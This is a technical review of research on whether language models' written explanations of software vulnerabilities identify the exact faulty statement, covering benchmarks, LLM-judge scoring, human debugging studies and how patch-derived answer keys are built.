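# Root-cause localisation by language models: can a written explanation pinpoint the faulty statement in a long program?

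## The question and why an exact location matters

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not. Analysts look for such flaws by reading source code, running programs on unusual inputs and using automated tools. In recent years they have also used large language models (LLMs), which take source code as text and answer questions about it in prose. A model can give a fluent explanation of why a program is vulnerable without identifying the faulty statement. Researchers call naming the place at fault *localisation*. Root-cause localisation means finding the code that makes the flaw possible, rather than the point where something visibly goes wrong. A general description leaves the reader more code to search when the program is longer.

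### One function, four answers

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, correctly judged a C function named `get_conn_text` vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong call. The model chose a call to `sprintf`, a standard function that writes formatted text into memory, because the call did not check how much space was available. The real flaw was in an earlier call to `strncpy`, which copies text. The model's answer mentioned that call too, but described it as "good practice".

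The function's name, the branch of code and the call all match CVE-2019-15026, the public record of a flaw in memcached, a program that websites use to keep data in fast memory. OSV's *CVE-2019-15026*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, ties the fix to `get_conn_text`. The memcached developers had limited the number of characters `strncpy` could copy to the size of the destination. They had missed that some fast versions of `strncpy` can read past the end of the *source* while looking for the zero byte that ends a string, as they explain in a patch comment in openSUSE's *File memcached-CVE-2019-15026.patch of Package memcached*. In Red Hat's *Bug 1753862 (CVE-2019-15026)* (2019), an engineer judged the likely harm to be low, a possible leak of fragments of the program's memory.

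The table separates four answers that a model can give about such a function.

| Answer | What it settles | Right answer for `get_conn_text` | Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the code is vulnerable | Yes | Yes |
| Weakness category | What kind of flaw it is | Out-of-bounds read | An unchecked write, by implication |
| Explanation | Why the flaw exists, in prose | The copy can run past the end of its source | `sprintf` writes without checking the space |
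| Location | Which code is at fault | The `strncpy` call | The final `sprintf` call |

Producing the verdict alone is *detection*. The categories usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each kind of weakness. A test that recorded only the verdict would have given the model full marks here. Similar cases occurred when Lu and colleagues ran ten other models, none newer than 2025, and they judged that 30.3% of those models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning.

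People easily confuse an explanation with a location because the two overlap. The model's explanation named a location, `sprintf`, but it was the wrong one. An explanation can also be correct without giving a location. "The function copies a string without regard to the length of its source" is a fair description of the memcached flaw, but in a function with six string copies it leaves the reader six places to look.

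### Line, statement, expression, root cause, trigger point

A location can be coarse or fine, and it can point at the origin of a flaw or at its effect. The C code below simplifies an example from *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024), a study of student programmers discussed again at the end of this section.

```
1  int count = read_number_from_network();
2  if (count > 0) {
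3      char **replies = malloc(count * sizeof(char *));
4      for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
5          replies[i] = read_string_from_network();
6  }
```

The program reads a number sent by another computer and checks that it is above zero. It then reserves memory for that many pointers (each holds the memory address of a string) and fills the memory in a loop.

A *line* is only a unit of layout. A *statement* is one complete instruction, and it may take up several lines, as the `for` loop does on lines 4 and 5. An *expression* is a part of a statement that produces a value. On line 3, the expression `count * sizeof(char *)` calculates how many bytes to reserve. On a machine that stores sizes in 32 bits, a large enough `count` makes this product too large to store, and the result wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves far too little memory, and the loop writes beyond it.

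The *root cause* is the code, or the missing code, that makes the flaw possible. Here it is the missing upper limit on `count`, which is most naturally located at the check on line 2. The *trigger point* is the statement where the flaw takes effect. Islam and colleagues choose line 3, where the arithmetic goes wrong, though one could argue for line 5, where the program first writes outside its memory. In `get_conn_text`, the `strncpy` call is both the root cause and the trigger point, since it introduces the flaw and performs the bad read. An expression-level answer would single out the limit that the developers passed to it.

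Islam and colleagues use "localisation" only for finding the line where the program will break, and treat finding the root cause as a further task. Other researchers use the word for both, as the rest of this report does.

### Where the question comes from

Much of the early work on language models and vulnerabilities checked only the verdict. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) also scored the text of each model's reasoning. Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, tested eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, on 228 pieces of C and Python code. They wrote 48 by hand, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by altering code, for instance by renaming functions. They found that models often gave an incorrect reason even when they had correctly recognised a flaw.

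In *VulDetectBench*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected to this way of measuring. They wrote that the "root cause" in SecLLMHolmes was the model's written reasoning, not a specific program statement or expression. For a program of hundreds of lines, they argued, such a response "cannot precisely pinpoint the location of the vulnerability", and a precise location would be more useful to a security analyst. Their benchmark has separate tasks for locating the root cause and the trigger point, and it asks the model to return code.

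Liu and colleagues make this objection as an argument in their related-work section. They did not give the same models the same programs, collect an explanation and a location from each, and compare the two, and they cited no study of analysts to support the point about usefulness. The objection is therefore best treated as a hypothesis with several parts, some more secure than others.

Part of the claim is true by definition, since a paragraph of prose is not a statement in a program, and a score for the paragraph is not a score for a location. But "cannot" is too strong, because a written explanation can pinpoint the flaw by quoting a line or naming a variable that appears only once. Whether it does so depends on what the question asks for and on the program. "The unchecked copy" may fit a single statement in a ten-line function but many in a function of several hundred lines. The root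 cause and trigger point may also be in different functions, which Liu and colleagues say happens often in real software. Their argument therefore depends heavily on program length, which an experiment could vary.

The remaining claim, that a location helps analysts more, is about people, and the evidence for it comes from outside the benchmarks.

### What happens to a finding

Lu and colleagues describe vulnerability handling as a pipeline in which a person or tool reports a possible flaw, an analyst works out why and how an attacker could exploit it, and a working demonstration or a patch confirms the analysis. Someone who receives a finding from a model has to check it, judge it and fix the flaw, and a vague or wrong location causes different problems at each step.

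An analyst checks a finding by reading the code it refers to. If the location is vague, the analyst has to search for the flaw first. A wrong location can be worse, because an analyst who looks at the named `sprintf` call and decides it is harmless has good reason to dismiss the whole report, even though the function does contain a flaw.

Judging a flaw means deciding whether it matters, which can depend on very fine detail. The memcached developers noted in their patch that the overlong read had no effect in any open-source version of `strncpy` they could find. Reaching that conclusion requires knowing the exact call and checking how different systems implement it, so a report of "unsafe string handling" would not be enough.

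A wrong location leaves users exposed when a developer relies on it to fix the bug. Lu and colleagues observe that a developer who followed the model's account of `get_conn_text` would probably change `sprintf` and leave the real bug in place. The developer might then close the report, making a second look less likely.

Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, that assessing a report takes hours to days per issue. He added that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Better reports take longer to assess than bad ones, because inspection exposes a fabricated report, while a technically correct one raises the harder question of whether the bug is a security problem. Later that month, in *ignore the slop*,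 Stenberg (2026) called the AI-assisted reports that curl receives typically accurate, though "much too wordy".

The volume of reports is large. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, sent curl a single message disclosing 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated one of them medium and 44 low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Other organisations try to sort findings before they reach a maintainer. In one pilot, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

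These accounts support the idea that checking and judging take the most work, and that an exact location should help most with those steps. The support is indirect, because Stenberg's hours and days cover the whole assessment, not only the search for the faulty statement. The form of the reports is also changing. Each of the 45 findings came with a reproducer, an input or small program that triggers the flaw, and many came with a suggested patch. An analyst with a reproducer can often find the trigger point by watching the program fail, without relying on the model's explanation. The root cause is harder to find this way because, as Islam and colleagues point out, it typically lies in code that ran earlier.

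### What studies of programmers found

Research on whether being shown a fault's location helps people debug is older than language models, and most of it concerns ordinary bugs. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested the common assumption in their field that a programmer who sees the faulty statement will recognise it and know what to do. They divided debugging into locating the fault, understanding it and correcting it, and suspected that tool builders had focused only on the first.

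Their main experiment gave 24 graduate students half an hour to repair a bug in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines and another half hour to repair one in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines. For one of the two tasks, each student had a tool that ranked statements by suspicion, placing statements higher if they ran more in failing tests than in passing ones. On the Tetris bug, students took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average with the tool and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ten strongest students were faster with the tool, taking 8 minutes 51 seconds against 14 minutes 28 seconds. The tool gave no significant improvement on the harder NanoXML bug.

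According to the logs, ten participants clicked on the faulty statement in the ranked list, but only one stopped there. The other nine kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso concluded that seeing the statement alone was not enough for people to understand the problem, and many participants asked for an explanation of why a statement was on the list. In a follow-up with ten more students, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris statement from 7th place to 35th and the NanoXML one from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, although a study of ten people could have detected only a very large one.

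This counts against the value of a location on its own. But the tool gave students a long list with the fault somewhere in it, so a student who clicked on the right entry had little reason to trust it over its neighbours. A model that names one statement and is usually right would help in a different way.

The same study also found some evidence that exact locations help. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square piece can turn. Several students without the tool left that setting alone and changed the code that calculates rotations, which made the symptom disappear. No student who used the tool for that bug did this. Parnin and Orso present the difference only as a preliminary observation, but it is the human counterpart of repairing `sprintf`, because people who lack a good location can fix the wrong thing and believe they have finished.

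Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016) surveyed 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries for *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*. About 91% required a tool to place the faulty item among its first five suggestions, according to *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (Polisetty, Miranskyy and Bener, 2019). To satisfy 90% of respondents, a tool would have to succeed 90% of the time and handle programs of a million lines. About 52% preferred the location to be a method (a single named function), and only about 26% preferred a whole file. These figures show demand for a location much narrower than a file, but not specifically for a statement. In the same survey, 85% wanted explanations, as *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) notes. One reason that paper gives is that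 programmers can accept or reject a suggested patch but may not know what to do with a location alone.

Only the study by Islam and colleagues deals with security flaws and separates the root cause from the trigger point. They asked 23 computer-science students to repair five vulnerable functions, giving them the CWE category and the vulnerable line for each. Fewer than half of them knew the CWE categories beforehand, and only 7.1% said they clearly understood the flaws from this information. About 22% asked for help finding the root cause. The researchers then built a tool, T5-RCGCN, that reports an additional line as the root cause, and gave its output to a different group of students. That group repaired 85.7% of the flaws, compared with 56.7% for the first group.

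The gap is statistically significant, but its size is in doubt. Elsewhere the same paper gives the first group's success rate on the same five functions as 36.2%, and it gives the rate for one of them, `readFile`, as 20% in one place and 78% in another. The second group did better on either figure. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The first group's categories and lines came from a majority vote among three older tools, while the second group's came from T5-RCGCN, so the extra line may not have been the only difference. T5-RCGCN also picks its root cause by scoring how strongly each earlier line influenced its own prediction, which can suggest the cause but doesn't guarantee it.

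Even if we accept the result, it shows only that a root-cause line helps people who already have a category and a trigger line. Islam and colleagues did not give any group a written explanation instead of the root-cause line, so their study does not show whether a good explanation would have helped the students as much.

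## Scoring a written explanation

Comparing a model's explanations with the locations it reports requires a way to score the explanations. They are harder to score than a yes-or-no verdict because two correct descriptions of the same flaw can use different words, and a wrong description can use nearly the same words as a right one.

Researchers usually write a reference explanation of why each piece of code is vulnerable, then give a model the code and ask for a verdict with a reason. They compare the reason with the reference, using either a formula that measures how similar the two texts are or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that decides whether they agree. They then combine the result with the verdict into a score.

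### Word overlap and a majority vote

In SecLLMHolmes, Ullah and colleagues automated every scoring step except writing the reference explanations. Three security experts wrote 100-word explanations for 48 of the 228 code samples, guided by the official CWE descriptions, and discussed them until they agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of the three then wrote the explanations for the other 180 samples alone.

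The eight models answered at different lengths, so Ullah and colleagues had GPT-4 extract each verdict and summarise each reason in 100 words. They compared each summary with the reference in three ways. First, they used ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. Second, they used cosine similarity, for which they converted each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and measured how close the lists were. Finally, they asked GPT-4 whether the two reasons agreed. An explanation counted as correct if it passed at least two of the three comparisons.

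To set cut-offs for the first two methods, the researchers read 50 pairs themselves. They report that ROUGE handled 43 of these correctly and GPT-4 handled 48. The ROUGE figure is biased upward because they chose its cut-off on the same 50 pairs. In a separate check of 100 examples, the vote was wrong on seven.

One of their cases shows why comparing words is risky. A C function prepares up to 31 characters of text for a web page and reserves four bytes of memory for each possible character. It replaces every ampersand with a five-character code, so a long string of ampersands overflows the memory. Google's codechat-bison, a version of PaLM 2, correctly called the function vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write, but it blamed a missing check on the input's length. The code does check the length, and the mistake is reserving only four bytes per character. A correct explanation would also mention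 the buffer, the input string and the out-of-bounds write, so a score based on shared words could easily accept the wrong one.

Ullah and colleagues' final score, the "correct reasoning rate", covers only correct verdicts that came with a reason. With one prompt, codechat-bison gave 24 correct verdicts and explained 15 of them, 14 properly. Its rate was therefore 93%, because the nine unexplained verdicts did not count. Another PaLM 2 model, chat-bison, showed the opposite mismatch when it noticed that a function blocked semicolons but not other characters that an attacker could use to insert a command, yet declared the function safe.

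### Where explanations go wrong

A similarity score does not show which part of an explanation is wrong. In *To Err Is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) read 300 answers by hand to find such errors. The answers came from 14 models, and each one called a function vulnerable. They covered 100 programs from SVEN, a set of real C and C++ functions averaging 168 lines. Three authors independently checked the answers for errors in finding the relevant statements, understanding them and drawing conclusions from them.

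No error was found in 44% of the answers. In 43%, the model had failed to find or understand an individual statement, while faulty logic affected only 9%. The most common problem was a check that the model overlooked or misread. Of 159 answers that discussed a bounds check (a test that a position lies inside the reserved memory) or a test for an empty pointer, 80 were wrong about it. The model misread string operations in 10% of the answers that discussed them, and arithmetic in 8%. A well-organised explanation can therefore rest on a false claim about one line.

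Marking by hand also produces errors, and one of the examples in *To Err Is Machine* appears to contain one. GPT-4's output included a warning that a repaired function could still overflow 32 bits when multiplying two counts by the size of a pointer. Steenhoek and colleagues marked this as a mistake because they calculated that the largest possible product fits. Each count can reach 32,767, and they took a pointer to occupy eight bytes, so the product can reach about 8.6 billion, while the 32-bit limit is about 4.3 billion. The result they print is the value left after the overflow. GPT-4's arithmetic was therefore right, though whether the program is in danger depends on how another function receives the size.

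### A right verdict with a wrong cause

Lu and colleagues wanted to know how often a model reaches the right verdict but gives a wrong explanation. They considered the descriptions in public vulnerability databases too brief to grade reasoning against. For each CVE, they gathered the description, the fix, the developers' discussion of it and sometimes screenshots from the bug report, and had GPT-5 combine them into a reference diagnosis. Its core is a root-cause statement, a short causal explanation linking the condition that triggers the flaw to the operation that goes wrong. GPT-5 also recorded whether the evidence was conclusive.

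In 94 cases it did not. Two authors reviewed these independently, with a third to break ties, and resolved 14 and discarded 80. This left 4,998 diagnoses. Most had not been checked by a person, so Lu and colleagues tested models only on those that had. Two authors worked out the root cause of 100 randomly chosen cases without seeing GPT-5's diagnosis, and their conclusions matched it every time. With the 14 resolved cases, that made 114 CVEs in 26 weakness categories. Each CVE appeared in a vulnerable and a patched version, for a total of 228 samples.

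Ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed every sample twice. The basic prompt supplied the code and its context, such as the functions that call it. The guided prompt also named a CWE category and asked whether a flaw of that kind was present. Each answer had to include a verdict and a separate root-cause field. GPT-5, now acting as judge, compared this field with the reference and returned MATCH or MISMATCH.

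Differences in wording did not matter. An answer received the label MISMATCH if it blamed a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential causal link, or gave only a generic explanation. Lu and colleagues then combined these labels with the verdicts as follows.

| Code | Model's verdict | Reason against reference | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | MATCH | Hit |
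| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | MISMATCH | Miss |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not used | Miss |
| Patched | Safe | Not used | Correct pass |
| Patched | Vulnerable | MISMATCH | False alarm |
| Patched | Vulnerable | MATCH | Correct pass |

The second row is the main change, since ordinary scoring would count that answer as a hit. The last row is lenient towards a model that flags patched code but recognises the repair or raises a concern other than the repaired flaw.

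Three standard measures summarise such a table. *Precision* is the share of reported items that are right, *recall* is the share of right items that the model reported, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Suppose a model is given 100 vulnerable functions and 100 patched ones. It flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the patched ones, and it gives the right cause for 50 of the 80. Ordinary precision is 67% (80 out of 120), recall is 80% and F1 is 73%. Under the rules of Lu and colleagues, with no lenient cases, precision is 56% (50 out of 90), recall is 50% and F1 is 53%.

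The model raised 120 alarms, but that calculation divides by only 90. The 30 alarms that named the wrong cause count as misses and are left out of precision, although an analyst would have had to investigate them. Counting them as false alarms would lower precision from 56% to 42%.

### What the ten models scored

For Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, detection F1 was around 60–65%, while reasoning F1 ranged from about 29% to 50% across the two prompts. The gap was wider for small models. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

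As mentioned in the previous section, 30.3% of correct verdicts (725 of 2,394) came with wrong reasoning. Naming the CWE category cut this share from 34.6% to 26.1%. The models gave 4,560 answers and half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have produced about 2,280 correct verdicts. The models produced only 114 more, so many of their correct verdicts were probably little better than guesses.

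Second, the 2,394 include patched functions that a model correctly called safe. They must, because with the basic prompt the models gave 1,172 correct verdicts but only 1,140 answers about vulnerable code. The 30.3% is therefore not the share of detected flaws for which a model gave the wrong cause. Reasoning recall is closer to what an analyst would want to know, since it is the share of real flaws that a model both flagged and explained.

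The models also showed weak understanding when tested on the patched versions. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the original and patched versions of a function in fewer than 30% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues tested whether correct explanations depended on superficial features, using 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with deliberate flaws. They removed comments and names that gave the answer away, then made a second copy of each program by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They left the lines containing the root cause unchanged. Every altered program had to compile, and two people confirmed that it still behaved the same way.

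Although the alterations left the faulty lines unchanged, many of the explanations changed, and average reasoning F1 with the basic prompt fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. Lu and colleagues call this a 26.7% reduction, but it is a drop of 26.7 percentage points, which halves the score. Grok 4 fell from 69% to 24%, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 89% to 72%. When the prompt included the CWE category, the average drop was 14.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly with that prompt, apparently because it recognised the alterations as artificial. The test programs are public, so some models may have seen the originals during training, which would explain part of the loss.

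The paper also sorts the faulty explanations into 12 kinds. Misreadings of code and errors of logic were the most common for every model, ahead of invented facts. One frequent kind ignored evidence against its own claim, such as a check already in the code. Steenhoek and colleagues had found similar errors by hand two years earlier.

### Marking against the patch

Lu and colleagues gave the models a fixed amount of surrounding code, so missing context might have caused some of the wrong explanations. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested an agent, meaning a language model that can search files and use tools over many steps. The main model forms a theory about a function and sends a smaller model to search the rest of the project for evidence. Sun and Meng ran DREA with three main models on 100 real flaws in Python projects, and also gave each main model the function alone.

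Sun and Meng gave their judge, GPT-4.1, the CVE description, the CWE category, the developers' message about the fix and the code change, instead of writing reference explanations. The judge checked whether each explanation named the right type of flaw, pinpointed the relevant code, identified the root cause and described an exploit consistent with the record. Sun and Meng combined these checks into a single outcome, accurate or inaccurate. They call a correct detection with an inaccurate explanation a "Lucky Hit". The counts below are out of 100 vulnerable functions.

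| Main model | Function alone: flagged | Function alone: right reason | With DREA: flagged | With DREA: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 23 | 80 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 | 29 | 59 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

Lucky Hits made up between 26% of detections (GPT-5.2 with the function alone) and 55% (DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA). With access to the whole project, every model explained more flaws correctly, but the number of detections rose by more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, flagged 41 more vulnerable functions with DREA but correctly explained only 13 more. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional flaws were harder. When models explained a flaw incorrectly, they often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was.

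These percentages are not comparable with the 30.3% that Lu and colleagues found, although they look worse. Sun and Meng divided by the number of vulnerable functions that a model had flagged, and left out correct verdicts on patched code. The two studies also used different languages, models and judges.

In a small exploratory run, Lu and colleagues tried two commercial coding agents that could search the project themselves. Claude Code reached a reasoning F1 of 78.5% and Codex 81.4%, well above the ten models in the main test. This suggests that some of the wrong explanations in that test came from limits on what the models could see and do.

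### Checking an explanation without a reference

Outside a benchmark there is no patch or reference explanation to compare against, so Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, instead checked whether each claim in an explanation is true of the code and consistent with the other claims.

In the opening example, a function removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is a use-after-free because it reads memory that the program has already freed. A comment beside the first step implies that the removal deletes the entry. The model relied on this comment, concluded that the memory was already free and identified the line after the removal as the fault. Its verdict and weakness category were correct, but the statement was wrong. An LLM judge without a reference read the same comment and accepted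 the answer.

The tool VERA requires the tested model to fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. The record lists the relevant variables, the order in which the program reserves, frees and uses memory, any weaknesses found, and the verdict. Ordinary software checks most of the record against the source code, and an LLM checks the parts that need interpretation.

Hu and colleagues report that an ordinary LLM judge missed about 87% of the cases in which VERA found an error. VERA is the standard in that comparison, and the ordinary judge read free-form answers while VERA read structured records. The gap also depended on the judge's instructions. When the researchers gave it a list of the eight kinds of error to look for, the judge flagged far more answers, and too many in nearly every category.

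VERA found errors about as often behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones. Mistakes about changes in the state of memory, for example, appeared in 39% of each group. But a record that identifies the flaw correctly can still fail because it omits one operation, and a consistent record can describe something other than the flaw in the CVE. This may partly explain why the error rates hardly vary with the verdict.

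Hu and colleagues tested VERA by inserting known errors into records. VERA caught every undeclared path, but with GPT-4.1 doing the interpretation it caught only 20–47% of the unsupported assumptions. The error in the cache example is of this second kind. The tests covered five weakness categories in C and C++, all concerning memory or other resources.

The paper also includes a hand audit of ordinary explanations that four models wrote on 64 use-after-free flaws. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The main results table does not show this. The nearest figure there is for Claude Sonnet 5, whose references to outside knowledge, such as other CVEs, were wrong 61% of the time.

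### How far to trust the judge

An LLM judge does better with a reference or a record of the known flaw. Four studies compared such judges with human experts.

| Study | What the judge compared | Answers people checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | Summary and reference explanation | 50 | 96% |
| Lu and colleagues | Two root-cause statements | 400 | 94.75% |
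| Sun and Meng | Explanation and the CVE record with its patch | 50 | 96% and 94% (two researchers) |
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) | Reported finding and evidence about the known flaw | 50 | 96% |

The samples of 50 are small, so agreement on 48 answers is compatible with a true rate between about 87% and 99%. Still, the judges were about as consistent as people. Sun and Meng's two researchers agreed with each other on 92% of cases, slightly less often than either agreed with the judge.

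In the two studies that separate wrong rejections from wrong acceptances, the judge tended to be too strict. Lu and colleagues found that 9% of its MISMATCH labels were wrong, against 1.5% of its MATCH labels. In the code-auditing study, both disagreements were cases where the judge had rejected a finding that the human annotators had accepted. A full check of everything that judge had accepted found one mistake. If Lu and colleagues' error rates also hold for the 2,394 correct verdicts, the share with wrong explanations falls only from 30.3% to about 29%.

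Agreement on one sample does not show that a judge is stable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges in general, warns that small changes in the input can produce completely different results. Hu and colleagues gave judge models the same explanations with two sets of instructions. In 57–76% of cases, depending on the model, the two assessments disagreed about whether an explanation contained an error.

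The critique also argues that a model's ability to judge a task may be limited by its skill at that task. This helps to explain the cache example, where judging the answer meant analysing the code. With a good reference, the judge can instead compare two short texts, which is easier. What the judge is assessing also matters. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations for ordinary program failures, LLM judges agreed well with 12 human raters about causes and suggested actions, but less well about brevity.

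Lu and colleagues also used GPT-5 both to draft the references and to judge the answers. People had checked every reference in the test, which reduces the concern, but GPT-5 might still favour answers phrased like its own. Comparing it with a judge from another company would have helped to check for this.

### What a MATCH establishes

A MATCH requires only a rough location for the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation of `get_conn_text` would fail because it attributes the fault to the wrong function call. An answer that names the right variable and the right missing check can pass without identifying the faulty line.

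For the six-line example in the previous section, a model might write that "`count` has no upper limit, so the size calculation can wrap round and the loop writes outside its memory". This is correct and specific, and it should earn a MATCH. But `count` appears on four of the six lines, and the explanation does not show whether the model would place the fault at the check on line 2 or the calculation on line 3. Sun and Meng's criterion, pinpointing the relevant code elements, comes closer to testing this but does not require a line. Their combined outcome also does not show how often models failed on that criterion alone.

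The test can be no more precise than the reference explanation, because an equally vague answer would match it. The rule against generic explanations catches some of these answers. But Lu and colleagues describe the judge as comparing two root-cause statements, and that comparison doesn't show how many places in the code would fit both.

A MATCH also covers only the stated cause. Lu and colleagues say that the label does not certify every step of the reasoning, so an answer can give the right cause and still contain a misreading of another line. An answer marked MISMATCH may still describe a real flaw other than the one in the CVE. Sun and Meng deliberately count such answers as inaccurate.

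In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, two of the researchers marked the lines containing each root cause in the Juliet programs so that later alterations would leave them unchanged. The team then included these lines in the reference explanations. They could have run a stricter test by asking the ten models to identify the lines and comparing their answers with the marked ones, but they asked only for a verdict and a root cause in prose.

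## Deciding which statement is the faulty one

Marked lines like those in the Juliet programs can serve as an *answer key*, the set of lines or statements that a test treats as correct. Without a key, nobody can score a reported location. Researchers mainly make keys by taking the lines that the developers' patch changed, planting a flaw and marking its location, or having experts read the code and mark the faulty statements. Whoever makes the key has to decide what counts as the faulty statement, and the three methods can give different keys for the same program.

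### Keys taken from the patch

Most answer keys for real vulnerabilities come from patches, which are public and which software can process by the thousand. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, describe the usual method. Researchers link each CVE to the commit (a recorded set of code changes) that fixed it. They label every function changed in that commit as vulnerable and treat the deleted or modified lines as the location of the flaw. Ahmed (2025), in *SecVulEval*, labels individual statements in much the same way.

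Developers often do several things in one commit. Someone who fixes a flaw may also rename a variable or tidy the layout, and the recipe counts those lines as faulty too. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people independently label each changed line in 3,498 commits that fixed ordinary bugs in 28 Java projects. They estimate that only 17–32% of the changes fixed the bug. Most of the other changes were to tests and documentation, which a key can leave out by ignoring those files. But even in production code, they estimate the share at 66–87%, which leaves 13–34% of the changes unrelated to the fix.

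Vulnerability datasets can have worse labels. Ouchebara and Dupont cite manual audits of three large ones, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul were correctly labelled, compared with 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul. A line-level answer key made from the same commits would mark lines as faulty in functions that have no flaw.

*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on failures in distributed systems, excludes large code reorganisations and patches dominated by unrelated clean-up. This gives a cleaner answer key, but it leaves only bugs with unusually small and tidy fixes.

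### When the fix only adds code

Filtering does not help when a fix only adds lines. In the invented C function below, the first byte of a message gives the number of characters in a name, and each character takes two bytes. The caller always supplies a 512-byte message buffer.

```
1  struct record { char name[64]; };
2  void save_name(struct record *r, const unsigned char *msg) {
3      size_t len = msg[0] * 2;
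4      memcpy(r->name, msg + 1, len);
5  }
```

The first byte can be as large as 255, so `len` can reach 510. The `memcpy` call, which copies that number of bytes, then writes far past the end of the 64-byte `name`. The developers fix the flaw by inserting two lines between lines 3 and 4:

```
+      if (len > sizeof(r->name))
+          return;
```

When a patch only adds lines, the usual method of labelling the deleted or modified lines as faulty produces an empty answer key. The added lines cannot be the key either, because they do not exist in the version the model reads.

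A model could reasonably give several answers. The missing check is the root cause, and the developers fixed the bug by adding it. But a missing check has no line of its own, so a model that has to return a line must choose a nearby one. Line 3 is also a fair answer, since it turns a number from outside the program into a size without limiting it, and a developer could repair the function by capping `len` there. The copy on line 4 is the trigger point, and a developer could put the limit there instead. Even line 1 is defensible, because a 510-byte `name` would hold the longest possible input.

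The key also depends on how the developers wrote the fix. Suppose they had placed the copy inside a new `if (len <= sizeof(r->name))` block. The program would behave exactly as it does with the first patch, but a line-by-line comparison would mark line 4 as modified because its indentation changed. An answer of "line 4" would then count as correct, although it matches nothing in the first patch.

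Fixes like this are common. Ouchebara and Dupont collected 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions in the VulSpot dataset, and in 32.6% of them the fix only inserted code. For about 27% of all functions, the patch gave an empty key. For another 5.9%, it marked lines for accidental reasons such as indentation. Three quarters of the functions come from the Linux kernel, which might have distorted the result, but the share was almost the same (32.4%) in a version of the dataset where only 30% came from the kernel. Insertion-only fixes were most frequent for memory leaks (42.3%) and for uses of null pointers, which refer to no valid memory (39.6%). Other datasets often drop these functions without saying so. Some record them as having no vulnerable line, so any location a model reports would count as wrong.

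Ouchebara and Dupont try to recover a location by linking the inserted code to an existing statement that uses the same variable. For CVE-2017-6435, where the fix adds a null-pointer check, their method marks the `memcpy` that uses the unchecked pointer. It would probably choose line 4 of `save_name` for the same reason. The method finds a location for 99.3% of the functions with empty keys, but that figure does not measure how many locations are right. The best available link was only a shared name for 27.7% of these functions, and only a position next to the new code for 7.6%. The researchers have not yet audited the linking rules by hand. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that patch lines could not adequately describe nearly 60% of their 1,000 samples, so *ChainVul* instead records the chain of statements and conditions that leads to the flaw.

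### Keys from planted flaws

Researchers who plant a flaw know where they put it. They can write a small program with a deliberate mistake and mark the faulty line in a comment, or change one statement in a program that works. This takes little effort, and the answer key contains no unrelated edits. Liu and colleagues use planted flaws for the location tasks in VulDetectBench.

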